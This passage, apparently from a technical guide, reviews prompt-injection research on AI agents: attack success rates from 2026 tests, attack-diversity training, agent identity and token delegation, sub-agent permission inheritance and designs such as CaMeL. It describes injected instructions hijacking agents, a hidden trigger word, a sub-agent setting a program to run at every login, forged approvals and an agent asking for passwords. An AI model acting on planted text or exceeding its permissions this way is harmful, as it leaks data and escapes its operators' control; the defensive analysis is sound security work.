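These models date from 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks comes from the testing method and would still mislead a tester today. Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL that settle the agent's plan before it reads untrusted data, because most of the chosen attacks could not have succeeded against them. Surviving an adaptive test shows only that these attackers, with this budget, did not find a way in.

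### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Developers also run automated attack tools against an agent, collect every text that hijacks it, and train the agent to resist those texts. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that a bigger collection often didn't produce a more robust agent.

He and colleagues ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks from AgentDyn. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, RL-Hammer hijacked the agent at least once on 33 percent of the tasks and collected 4,282 working attacks. PISmith did so on 69 percent and collected 7,132. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo cases, using three attack methods not used in training. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and with two ways of training. The table shows in how many of the 40 cases the most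 successful of the three attack methods worked.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of clean runs | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of clean runs | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but only the first gap is large, and the others are one or two cases. Both agents in the comparison were trained, so it does not show that training made either of them easier to hijack than the original model. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers picked the 40 cases because simple attacks already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates would therefore probably be lower on a random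 selection of cases.

He and colleagues suspect that the collections consist largely of duplicates. An attack tool rewarded for each success can keep earning rewards by repeating a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these compare only wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it satisfied its variety check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

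To test the idea, He and colleagues used a language model to describe the technique behind each attack, reduced the descriptions to a list of basic techniques, and scored how well that list explained a separate set of attacks. If a tool kept finding new techniques, the score should have risen as its collection grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 out of 1 on Qwen3-4B, while PISmith's stagnated or fell after an early point. This supports the claim that both tools reuse techniques. It does not prove that the repetition caused the difference in robustness, since the two tools' collections may differ in other ways.

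Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique missing from the list. It reached about 0.60 on the same measure. Attackers who kept rewriting their texts succeeded in at most 10 percent of the 40 cases against the three trained models that faced them. The trained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 65 percent compared with 62 percent. Standard training had done more harm to performance on ordinary tasks, with one version of Llama-3.1-8B falling from 40 percent to 15 percent.

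If a vendor says it trained its agent on thousands of successful attacks, a buyer should ask how many distinct techniques those attacks used and whether the final test used techniques that were absent from the training.

### Rates from 2026

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 breaks its results down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. The table covers Opus 5 with extended thinking, which has the model reason at length before it acts.

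| Setting | Source of the attacks | Attempts per scenario | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks (IPI benchmark) | Public contest | 1 | 0.2% chance of success | Not reported |
| Mixed tasks (IPI benchmark) | Public contest | 15 | 2.0% chance of at least one success | Not reported |
| Coding | Shade, an automated attacker | 200 | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts; 4 of 40 scenarios |
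| Computer use | Shade | 200 | 0.54% of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser | Professional red-teamers | 10 | 3.70% of attempts; 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts; 0 of 129 scenarios |

In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards are probes that check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

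Anthropic tested its own model here, but outsiders supplied much of the material. The security company Gray Swan makes Shade and built the indirect prompt injection (IPI) benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. The benchmark grew out of a public contest described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and both government institutes. The benchmark is more independent than a purely internal test, but the companies whose models it ranks helped design it.

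On the IPI benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5 percent of the time against Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic tested these models through their public interfaces, which may or may not include extra safeguards. The benchmark replays a fixed set of 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. It therefore has the weakness that Nasr and colleagues identified, and a determined attacker working on Opus 5 itself could well do better than 2.0 percent. Shade comes closer to an adaptive attacker, but in the coding test it had practised on earlier models before Anthropic ran it against Opus 5. Anthropic had also planned a bug bounty in which people would attack Opus 5 directly, but had no results when it published the card.

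Success rates in one setting are a poor guide to those in another. Without added safeguards, planted instructions succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 in 0.45 percent of attempts in the coding test and 29.7 percent in the browser test. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 7.03 and 31.5 percent. Extended thinking made Opus 4.8 more resistant in the coding test but less resistant in the browser test. A company that runs a browser agent should look for browser results, and preferably test its own configuration.

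Comparing results from one card to the next is also difficult. Anthropic replaced an earlier Gray Swan benchmark with the IPI because its models were scoring near the maximum. An earlier Anthropic browser test allowed 100 attempts per environment, while the July test allowed ten. The most reliable comparison is between models in the same table, where Opus 5 does much better than Opus 4.8 in every setting. Without added safeguards, the number of browser scenarios in which an attack succeeded fell from 81 to 11.

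### What small rates add up to

An attacker can usually try more than once. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a planted instruction succeeds in 0.2 percent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is about 63 percent (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰). A company that ran only 20 attempts against the same agent would have a 96 percent chance of seeing no successes.

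Even if every attempt in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. If the rate were 1 percent, 300 attempts would all fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Seeing 300 failures and no successes therefore rules out rates above roughly 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, but not lower ones. As a rule of thumb, the 95 percent upper limit after n failures and no successes is about 3 divided by n.

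The most widely reported number in the Opus 5 card comes from the browser test with safeguards, in which no attack succeeded. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on that result. The test made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, or 1,290 in total, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.23 percent per attempt. But repeated attempts at one scenario provide less information than attempts at different ones. Counting only the scenarios, up to about 2.3 percent of similar scenarios could be breakable. Both limits assume that future attacks resemble the ones tested, and neither covers techniques the red-teamers did not think of. The same article notes that OpenAI had conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

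Real attempts are seldom independent. The next table compares the formula's predictions with testers' results. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark covered in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The others come from the Opus 5 card, and all the Opus 5 figures are for the model without added safeguards.

| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted chance of at least one success | Observed |
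|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |

The formula overestimates every time because successes cluster in a few weak scenarios. In the computer-use test, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54 percent) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. In that scenario, the attacker succeeded about once in every 13 tries.

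When successful attacks cluster in a few deployments, the average success rate doesn't show who is at risk. Suppose attempts succeed 10 percent of the time against one deployment in 50 and never against the rest, which also averages 0.2 percent. An attacker who makes 500 attempts on one randomly chosen deployment has only a 2 percent chance of success, because 49 in 50 deployments never fall, but the operator of a weak deployment faces an almost certain breach under the same attack. If the attacker instead makes one attempt on each of 500 randomly chosen deployments, the chance of at least one success is still about 63 percent.

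Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that increase the risk. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. The search by Nasr and colleagues needed a median of 13 attempts to break an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in a given scenario. A single text on a public web page may also reach thousands of copies of the same agent. If it works on one copy, it will probably work on many, so the harm could happen all at once. But repeated attempts also give a defender more chances to notice the attack, as Anthropic points out.

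Safeguards may also help less as attempts add up. VentureBeat reported a test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, in which a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

### Attempts and damage on the open web

Laboratory tests measure how often an attack succeeds once it reaches an agent. To estimate the risk to a real deployment, a team also needs to know how often attackers try and how much harm follows when they succeed.

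Researchers can search a public archive of web pages, such as Common Crawl, and count the pages that contain planted instructions, but this count measures attempts at most. It could overstate the damage on the web, because some of the pages may be jokes or researchers' experiments, and a page does no harm unless an agent reads it, follows it and has permission to do something damaging. It could also miss the attacks that matter most to a company, because the archive leaves out private email and shared documents, the route that EchoLeak used.

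Damage leaves evidence such as an unauthorised payment, a leaked file or a log showing that an agent acted on a stranger's text. Victims may not notice the damage or may not disclose it, so a lack of reported losses is weak evidence of safety. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to attack agents with planted instructions. This is evidence of intent and gives defenders a reason to prepare, but it doesn't measure how often attacks occur or how much victims lose.

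A company can collect better figures about itself by counting the suspicious texts that reach its agents, how many of these the agents read, how many tool calls followed and how many of those calls caused harm. Multiplying a laboratory success rate by the number of planted web pages would skip most of these steps.

### What multi-agent tests leave unmeasured

AgentDojo and the tests in the Opus 5 card measure one agent at a time. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is a security evaluation of multi-agent systems. Forty-two test an attack or failure, and 16 of those also test a defence.

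Most of the works cannot show whether having several agents made a difference. In 21 works, the attack has a version that would work on a single agent, so the researchers could have run the comparison described earlier for the salary leak, but they did so in only six. Thirty-six works, including some of those 21, study effects that need a group, such as collusion, and only 12 of these tested what happens when the agents' interaction changes.

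The works also define attack success rate differently. Suppose the recruiting company runs its cover-letter test 100 times. The planted request appears in the database agent's report in 60 runs, the orchestrator acts on it in 20, and an email with salary offers goes out in five. A tester could report a success rate of 60, 20 or 5 percent. The 5 percent figure measures the leak, and the other two show where the system stopped the attack. Yang and colleagues recommend stating what each rate counts and reporting the stages separately when a study makes claims about how an attack spreads. Thirteen of the 44 works calculate their own attack success rate, and ranking systems by these numbers would be a mistake unless the definitions match.

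Detailed logs do not show what caused a failure either. Of the twenty works that examine full records of what the agents did, Yang and colleagues found only one that maps which events depended on which. A record might show that one agent read a hostile document, a second updated shared memory and a third sent an email, without showing that the document led to the email. To check, a tester can replay the run without the document or the memory entry and see whether the email still goes out.

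The largest gap in the tests is systems whose members change. In 42 of the 44 works the set of agents stays fixed, and the other two let agents create new ones only under a single administrator. The tests therefore provide little evidence about what happens when an unknown agent from another organisation joins, gains trust and later loses its access. A company that plans to let its recruiting agents deal directly with an outside agency's agents would have to build that test itself, and check that the agency's agents lose access to all candidate data when the contract ends.

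## Give each agent an identity and limited permissions

No test can rule out a successful attack, and the damage from one depends on what the hijacked agent has permission to do. Systems control this through authentication, which verifies who is making a request, and authorisation, which determines what that party may do. Both are routine when an employee logs in to a database, but they are harder for an agent because one person wants something done, a model chooses the action, and several other agents may handle the request.

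### Whose identity the agent uses

The database agent in the recruiting system could reach the candidate database in any of three ways:

| The agent acts | What it can reach | Whom the database log names |
|---|---|---|
| As the recruiter, using her password or logged-in session | Everything the recruiter can reach | The recruiter |
| As itself, using its own account | Everything its account can reach, whoever is asking | The agent |
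| As itself, on behalf of the recruiter | Only what both the recruiter and the agent may reach | Both |

Letting the agent act as the recruiter takes the least effort to set up. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, describes people sharing their own credentials with agents as a common pattern. The agent then has far more access than any one task needs, and an investigator who finds that the recruiter's account exported the salary file can't tell whether she or her agent did it. The same happens when an employee runs an agent on a laptop under her own user account. The problem is even harder for public websites, which don't control the agents that visit and may mistake an agent with a customer's password for the customer.

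Giving the agent its own account partly corrects the record but can create a confused deputy. If the database agent serves both junior recruiters and the head of HR, its account needs access to everything the head of HR might request. A junior recruiter could then use the agent to get records she could not open herself, and the log would not show that she had asked for them. A separate agent account suits work that no individual requests, such as a nightly check for duplicate applications.

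For most other work, the agent should act as itself on behalf of a user. NIST recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of whoever operates them. The permissions for a given task are then the overlap of three sets:

allowed = (what the recruiter may do) ∩ (what the agent may do) ∩ (what the task needs)

The last set matters most against prompt injection. The first two would not have stopped the salary leak, because the recruiter and the database agent both had access to the salary offers. Comparing cover letters does not require salary offers, so a permission limited to that task would have excluded them.

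### What an access token carries

An access token is a digital pass that software attaches to a request. (It is unrelated to the tokens that a model processes.) Many systems use the JSON Web Token (JWT) format, which is a short list of labelled fields with the issuer's cryptographic signature. If anyone edits a field, the signature no longer matches. A token for the database agent might look like this:

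| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The recruiter | Identifies whose authority the agent is using |
| Actor | The database agent | Identifies the agent making the request |
| Scope | Read applications for post 14 | Limits what the request can do |
| Audience | The candidate database | Makes other services reject the token |
| Expiry | Five minutes after issue | Limits how long a stolen token works |

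OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access without handing over a password. One of its extensions, token exchange, lets a program trade one token for another. It could serve the recruiting system as follows:

1. The recruiter logs in, and the orchestrator receives a token with her as the subject.
2. The orchestrator delegates a search. The database agent's software sends the recruiter's token to the company's authorisation server, along with proof of the agent's own identity.
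3. The server checks whether this agent may act for this recruiter. If so, it issues a narrower token that names both of them.
4. The agent's software attaches the new token to the query. The database checks the signature and the fields, then logs both names.

Stored keys leak, so they are a risky way for the agent to prove its identity in step 2. NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and Moltbook, a social network for agents, exposed its members' credentials. With the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), nobody has to store a long-lived secret alongside the agent. Software that implements SPIFFE checks a running program's properties, such as which machine it runs on and how it was started, and then issues the program a short-lived cryptographic identity. The company can reserve the name "database agent" for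 programs that pass this check.

SPIFFE identifies a running program but doesn't monitor what the model inside it is doing. A database agent that has just read a hostile cover letter would still pass the identity check and receive its token. Agents that share a process may also share an identity, so a company that wants to tell them apart should run them in separate processes.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), another OAuth extension, requires the sender to sign each request with a private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. DPoP does not help when an attacker steers the agent that holds the key. Software outside the model should attach the tokens to requests, because a credential that enters the model's text can leak through any message the agent writes.

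OAuth and similar frameworks predate agents, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that they assume predictable software and a single authenticated party. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains one of the main login standards, told NIST that the identity layer is still maturing, but agents and their users expect fine-grained results from it.

### What NIST has proposed so far

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from February, proposes doing this for agents. It relies on existing standards and lists OAuth (which MCP already uses) for authorisation, OpenID Connect for login, SPIFFE for identifying programs, SCIM for creating and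 removing identities across systems, and NGAC for detailed access rules. The possible demonstrations cover agents for office work, security analysis and software development.

In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues put the hardest problems to the public as questions. They ask how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict at deployment what it will do. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, since a user allowed to see each source may not be allowed to see the combination. They exclude outside agents from untrusted sources, so the first demonstrations would not help the recruiting company deal with an outside agency's agents.

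The paper drew more than 600 responses, which informed the August post. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to change the record of its actions. The principles also cover consumer agents, which the concept paper had left for later.

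NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully meet every principle. In mid-November, NCCoE was still inviting comments on its project web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which also offered a summary of earlier comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) NCCoE has not yet published the planned practice guide, which will include architectures and build details. Companies deploying agents now can therefore work from principles and established standards, but they have no tested NIST design to copy. OpenAI's guide for enterprises cites a draft internet specification for agent authentication and labels it a work in progress.

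### How permissions should shrink, and how they grow

Suppose the recruiter asks for a comparison of the applicants for post 14. The orchestrator delegates the search to the database agent, which creates a sub-agent to read each cover letter. The permissions could shrink like this:

| Party | Permission | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Read all candidate records; send email; message staff | When she logs out |
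| Orchestrator | Delegate reading applications for post 14; delegate messages to the hiring manager | 10:30 |
| Database agent | Read applications for post 14 | 10:10 |
| Cover-letter sub-agent | Read one cover letter | 10:02 |

Each permission falls within the one above it and expires no later. A sentence planted in the cover letter now reaches an agent that can only read that letter and report back. The sentence may still reach the database agent and the orchestrator through the report, but neither can read salary offers for other posts or email an outsider.

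The company can give the orchestrator a token that only the authorisation server accepts. The orchestrator can then ask the server to issue a narrower token to another agent, but cannot query the database itself. If agents can pass on only the permissions they hold, the orchestrator would otherwise seem to need every permission in the system.

Agent frameworks do not necessarily work this way. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examined three open-source frameworks, mainly OpenClaw, a popular system for running personal agents. When an OpenClaw agent creates a sub-agent with its own ongoing conversation, the sub-agent receives the parent's chat history and tool configuration. By default, it can also use every tool except four that manage sessions. OpenClaw merges the parent's stored logins into the sub-agent's, so the sub-agent can use them where it has none of its own.

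Under these defaults, the sub-agent that reads cover letters could inherit the database agent's login and query every candidate record. If the database agent had inherited the orchestrator's login, and the orchestrator was running on the recruiter's account, the sub-agent would have all of the recruiter's access. The agent most exposed to text from strangers would then be one of the most powerful in the system, though nobody had decided to give it those permissions.

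Cai and colleagues showed in separate tests that sub-agents inherit instructions and tools from the main agent. In one test, they told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever it saw the word "popcorn", then had it create a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. Nobody mentioned the file to the sub-agent, but it read the file out when they sent it the word "popcorn". In another test, a sub-agent whose initial task had nothing to do with running commands launched a program and set it to start at every login. The researchers had switched on command-line access in a largely default installation, and nothing in the framework stopped the sub-agent.

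They reproduced the weaknesses with models from five other vendors, which supports their view that the fault lies in the framework. They demonstrate working attacks but report no success rates, so the evidence does not show how often an attacker would succeed. They also describe credential inheritance but do not demonstrate it separately. The two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, start each sub-agent from a prompt written for its role, which limits what the sub-agent inherits. Neither enforces a list of permitted tools for each role.

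As a remedy, Cai and colleagues propose a registry outside the model. When an agent creates a sub-agent, the registry records which tools the sub-agent's role requires and refuses any permission that the parent lacks. Software checks each tool call against this record, which nobody can change while the sub-agent is running. Cai and colleagues explain how the registry would have blocked the unauthorised program but report no test of a working version. Another drawback is that permissions are fixed at the start, so a sub-agent that turns out to need another tool has to stop, and its parent has to create a replacement.

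### Tying a token to what the user asked for

A scope such as "read candidate records" covers thousands of queries, most of them irrelevant to any one request. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, let a program request narrower access, such as permission to read the cover letters for post 14. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, are meant to carry details of the original request along a chain of services so that each service can narrow the permission.

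Agentic JWT, which Abhishek Goswami proposed in 2025, is designed to bind each action to the user's intent. Its tokens can tie a call to a particular step in a planned workflow. They identify an agent by a cryptographic fingerprint of its prompt, tools and configuration, so an altered agent no longer matches its registered identity. Each handoff adds a signed statement of which agent may do the next part. A payment service at the end of the chain could then check that a payment belonged to the workflow the user started and that the right agent was making it.

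The fingerprint would detect changes to an agent's standing instructions, but not a sentence planted in a cover letter, because that sentence arrives as data and leaves the prompt and tools unchanged. The check on the workflow step could still stop the attack if the planted sentence called for an action outside the plan.

How well this works depends on how precisely the system records the user's intent. The request "Compare the applicants for post 14" leaves unclear whether the agent may look at salary offers, so a person or program has to translate it into permitted actions. If a model does this after reading the cover letters, a sentence planted in one of them can influence the translation, and every token issued afterward will carry the altered permissions. The translation should happen before any agent reads untrusted data, or follow fixed rules for each type of request.

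### Taking authority back

If the recruiter cancels her request, or the security team discovers that the database agent has been following a planted instruction, the company must withdraw permissions that several agents have already passed on. The Technology Policy Institute reports that some companies and standards bodies asked NIST for revocation at machine speed, fast enough to stop software that acts without waiting for people.

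A service can check a signed token without contacting the issuer. This makes checks fast, but the service may keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. An agent that makes one call per second could make up to 300 more calls on a five-minute token. The service could ask the issuer about every request instead, but that adds delay and makes the issuer a point of failure.

Delegation can extend this period. If every exchange produces a new ten-minute token, an agent could exchange its token in the tenth minute and the next agent could do the same, so authority that should have lasted ten minutes would last almost 30. The server can prevent this by making each new token expire no later than the one it came from. It can also record which tokens came from which, so that cancelling one cancels every token derived from it, though services that do not check with the server will still miss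 the cancellation.

Agents keep what they have already read even after their tokens are cancelled. Cai and colleagues point out that a sub-agent works from a copy of its parent's context made when the sub-agent was created, so it keeps a hostile instruction even if someone later removes it from the parent. They propose that the parent mark revoked information in a shared log, which sub-agents check before acting. If the model does the checking, it may fail to respond correctly, so they suggest a stronger version in which ordinary software rejects any change based on revoked information. Neither version can undo disclosures already made, such as a sent email or a salary someone has seen.

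The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting permissions only when a task needs them and revoking them immediately afterwards. This leaves less to revoke in an emergency. This approach is awkward for recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar from the day's email, because having to renew the agent's access every day defeats the purpose of using one.

### What happens when the reviewing agent fails

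Some systems have one agent review requests before another carries them out. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether authorisation outside the model can contain the damage when that review fails.

Their system has four parts. The Supervisor is ordinary code that passes each task along in a fixed order. The Researcher retrieves information, the Validator approves or rejects the task, and the Executor carries out approved actions on a database of 1,000 email headers from the energy company Enron. The Researcher and the Validator run on gemma4:31b-cloud, a version of Google's open Gemma 4 model. The researchers wrote 60 tasks covering 13 types of action, and labelled 36 safe and 24 unsafe.

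The Executor can apply two checks. One requires a signed, single-use token for the specific task. The other uses a "policy oracle", code that looks up whether the company's policy permits the proposed action on the resources involved. The oracle never reads the retrieved documents or relies on the Validator's assessment.

Safin and colleagues tried two attacks. In "memory poisoning", they replaced the Validator with a script that forged an approval and signed a matching token with the system's own key. In "agent hijacking", the Researcher retrieved a document containing a fabricated approval, and the real Validator had to decide what to make of the resulting summary. To separate a failed review from a harmful action, they defined

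Judgment Bypass Rate = unsafe attacked tasks that got past genuine review ÷ all unsafe attacked tasks

The table gives averages over three runs. The Observer in the last row is an extra step described below.

| Attack | Token and policy checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked | Judgment Bypass Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 0% | 0% | 100% |
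| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 59.3% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 49.1% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking, with Observer | On | 0% | 7.4% | 4.2% |

With the checks on, the forged approvals no longer led to any unsafe action. The test measures what happens after a review has failed. The script never called a model, so the 100 percent bypass rate doesn't measure how easily the model can be fooled.

Safin and colleagues also tested each check on its own, in a single run. The policy oracle alone blocked every unsafe task, while the token check alone made no difference, because the attacker had the signing key and could produce valid tokens. A signature shows only who issued an approval, so somebody still has to decide whether the action is permitted. Signed tokens may well stop an attacker who lacks the key, but the researchers did not test that case. A company should keep the signing key in a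 separate service, where a compromised reviewer cannot reach it.

The perfect score also depends on a policy that classified every task correctly. The oracle's main policy copied the researchers' labels of which tasks were unsafe. The researchers repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions that did not use the labels, and again no unsafe task went through. But the same group wrote the tasks and both policies, and the handwritten list agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. The experiment shows that code can reliably enforce a correct policy when a reviewing agent fails. It provides little evidence about how hard it would be to write such a policy for a company whose staff make thousands of different requests.

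The hijacking attack caused no unsafe actions even with the checks off, but it made the Validator reject about half of the legitimate tasks. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the company's work would have succeeded. The drop from 59.3 to 49.1 percent is not a benefit of the checks, since they can only block tasks, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The Observer, an extra call to the same model, removes claims of prior approval before the Validator sees them, which allowed most of the legitimate work to continue. With the Observer in place, three of the 72 unsafe attempts got past the Validator, and the policy oracle blocked them. The fabricated approval was conspicuous, so the Observer would probably do worse against a subtler one.

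### What a narrow permission leaves open

In the recruiting system, the company could allow the notification agent to message only the hiring manager for post 14. Software outside the model would check the recipient of every message against this limit. The agent could then no longer email the applicant, however persuasive the cover letter is, which would prevent the last step of the salary leak. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends limiting outgoing email to approved recipients.

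The agent can still send the hiring manager anything it has received. It could tell her that the applicant passed an interview that never took place, or include salary offers for jobs she has nothing to do with. It could also ask her to forward a file to an address from the cover letter, and if she did, she would become the next confused deputy. A policy that checks only the action and the recipient would approve all of these messages. Safin and colleagues' oracle is similarly limited, because it checks only the action and its resources.

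To prevent excessive disclosure, the software can also check that both the sender and the recipient have a right to the data. To reduce false statements, it can fill in a fixed template with the applicant's name, interview result and appointment time directly from the database. The agent would choose only the applicant and the template. It could still choose the wrong applicant, and the database could contain a false entry, but the agent could no longer invent an interview result or add a request to forward files.

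Templates also remove much of the reason for using a language model. They suit routine invitations, but an agent limited to them cannot explain why one applicant's experience fits a job better than another's. A person may have to check messages that need free text.

### When a person should approve an action

The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking for confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. In the recruiting system, sending a job offer or a rejection needs confirmation because the message leaves the company, affects someone's livelihood and cannot be recalled, while reading an application for the right post does not. A daily review may be enough for changes to an applicant's status that staff can easily reverse before the applicant hears about them, but a change that automatically triggers a rejection email needs approval beforehand.

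A person should not have to approve a decision when a fixed rule is enough. For example, the notification agent may never email salary offers to applicants, so software can block those emails without asking anyone. Human approval is more useful when the decision depends on context, such as whether a rejection letter is fair and accurate.

NIST warns that asking users for permission too often can cause consent fatigue, in which they learn to click "allow" automatically to keep their work moving. It compares this to attacks that repeatedly send people login prompts until they accept one. The comparison is plausible, but NIST's post gives no measurements of how people respond to agents' requests. The Frontier Model Forum calls for research on the effect of fatigue and warns that approval steps may create only an illusion of oversight if users click through them. It adds that people cannot realistically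 check every output when many agents work in parallel.

Suppose a recruiter receives 100 approval requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, so she sees a harmful one about once every two working weeks. If she approves everything without reading it, she will still be right 99.9 percent of the time, and the company can't tell from her approval rate or accuracy that she has stopped checking. To find out, it can occasionally insert harmless test requests that she should reject, such as a rejection letter addressed to the wrong applicant, and record how often she catches them.

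Approvers also need the right information. "Send update to candidate?" is not enough to judge a message. For an outgoing email, the recruiter should see:

- the exact recipient and the full text, including attachments and the real addresses behind any links
- which agent wants to send it, and which of her requests it serves
- where the content came from, especially if the agent had read material from outsiders
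- what will happen if she approves, and whether anyone can undo it.

Ordinary software should build this display from the actual tool call, because a planted instruction can shape a summary written by the agent. The approval should apply only to that recipient and that text, and any change should require a new approval. The approval should go directly from the approval screen to the email service. Otherwise, an agent might accept a sentence in a document claiming that the recruiter has already agreed, the kind of forgery that Safin and colleagues tested. Tracing where content came from is the most difficult item on the list, and Booth and colleagues say the NCCoE project may explore tracking the origin of prompts and input data.

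Approving a plan for the whole task can reduce interruptions. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which the user agrees to a set of actions in advance. The recruiter could approve reading the applications for post 14, drafting a comparison and sending it to the hiring manager, and the software would ask her again only if an agent tried something else. But she would be approving the comparison before an agent had written it, so the plan would not protect the hiring manager from a false one.

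Agents can also misuse the approval channel. MCP has a feature called elicitation, which lets software ask the user for more information during a task. A hijacked agent could use it to ask for the recruiter's password, then act as her and bypass every restriction on its own account. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information. The company can go further by making its login page the only place where staff enter passwords and telling them that no agent will need one.

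## Keep untrusted data from choosing an agent's actions

Narrow permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do. A team can also stop untrusted data from controlling which permitted actions an agent takes. In the recruiting system, something has to read the cover letters, but nothing in a cover letter should determine whether an email goes out or who receives it.

### Training, filtering and enforcement

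A team can defend the model itself, the text that reaches it, or the software around it.

Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, or change the input text with defences such as filters and delimiters. *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, an October 2026 paper by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, points out that both approaches generally depend on learned behaviour and so give no hard guarantee. These defences can still considerably reduce how often attacks succeed, but the adaptive attacks described earlier broke several of them.

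Software around the model can enforce rules regardless of what the model does. Like a parameterised database query, it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the hostile text. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes such defences as tracking where information came from, how it spreads and whether it may influence a sensitive action.

Only this kind of defence can offer a guarantee, and the guarantee holds only under certain assumptions:

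- The user's request and the tool descriptions contain no hostile text.
- The labels on the data correctly state where it came from.
- The policies forbid the right things.
- The enforcing software has no gaps.

The assumption about the user's request can easily fail. If the recruiter pastes an applicant's message into her request, the system treats the applicant's words as hers. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025), whose company sells security products, propose screening the request before the agent sees it. But screening is a filter, so it would bring back the uncertainty that the design was meant to remove.

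The choice also depends on who is defending, because few companies that deploy agents can retrain the model. The Frontier Model Forum leaves the model's resistance to prompt injection to developers and points deployers towards controls in their own infrastructure.

### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern in 2023, which divides an agent's work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls. Untrusted data goes only to the quarantined model, which has no tools.

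When a task involves cover letters, ordinary software passes them to the quarantined model and stores its answer under a name such as "summary 1". The planning model can then have the software send "summary 1" to the hiring manager without the planning model reading it. A sentence planted in a cover letter may completely mislead the quarantined model and ruin the summary, but that model can't send an email or query a database.

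### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind and academic researchers, turns the pattern into a program. Suppose the recruiter asks a single agent with all the recruiting tools to compare the applicants for post 14 and email the comparison to the hiring manager.

1. The planning model receives her request and a description of each tool, including the format of its results.
2. Before anything reads a cover letter, the planning model writes a program for the whole task.
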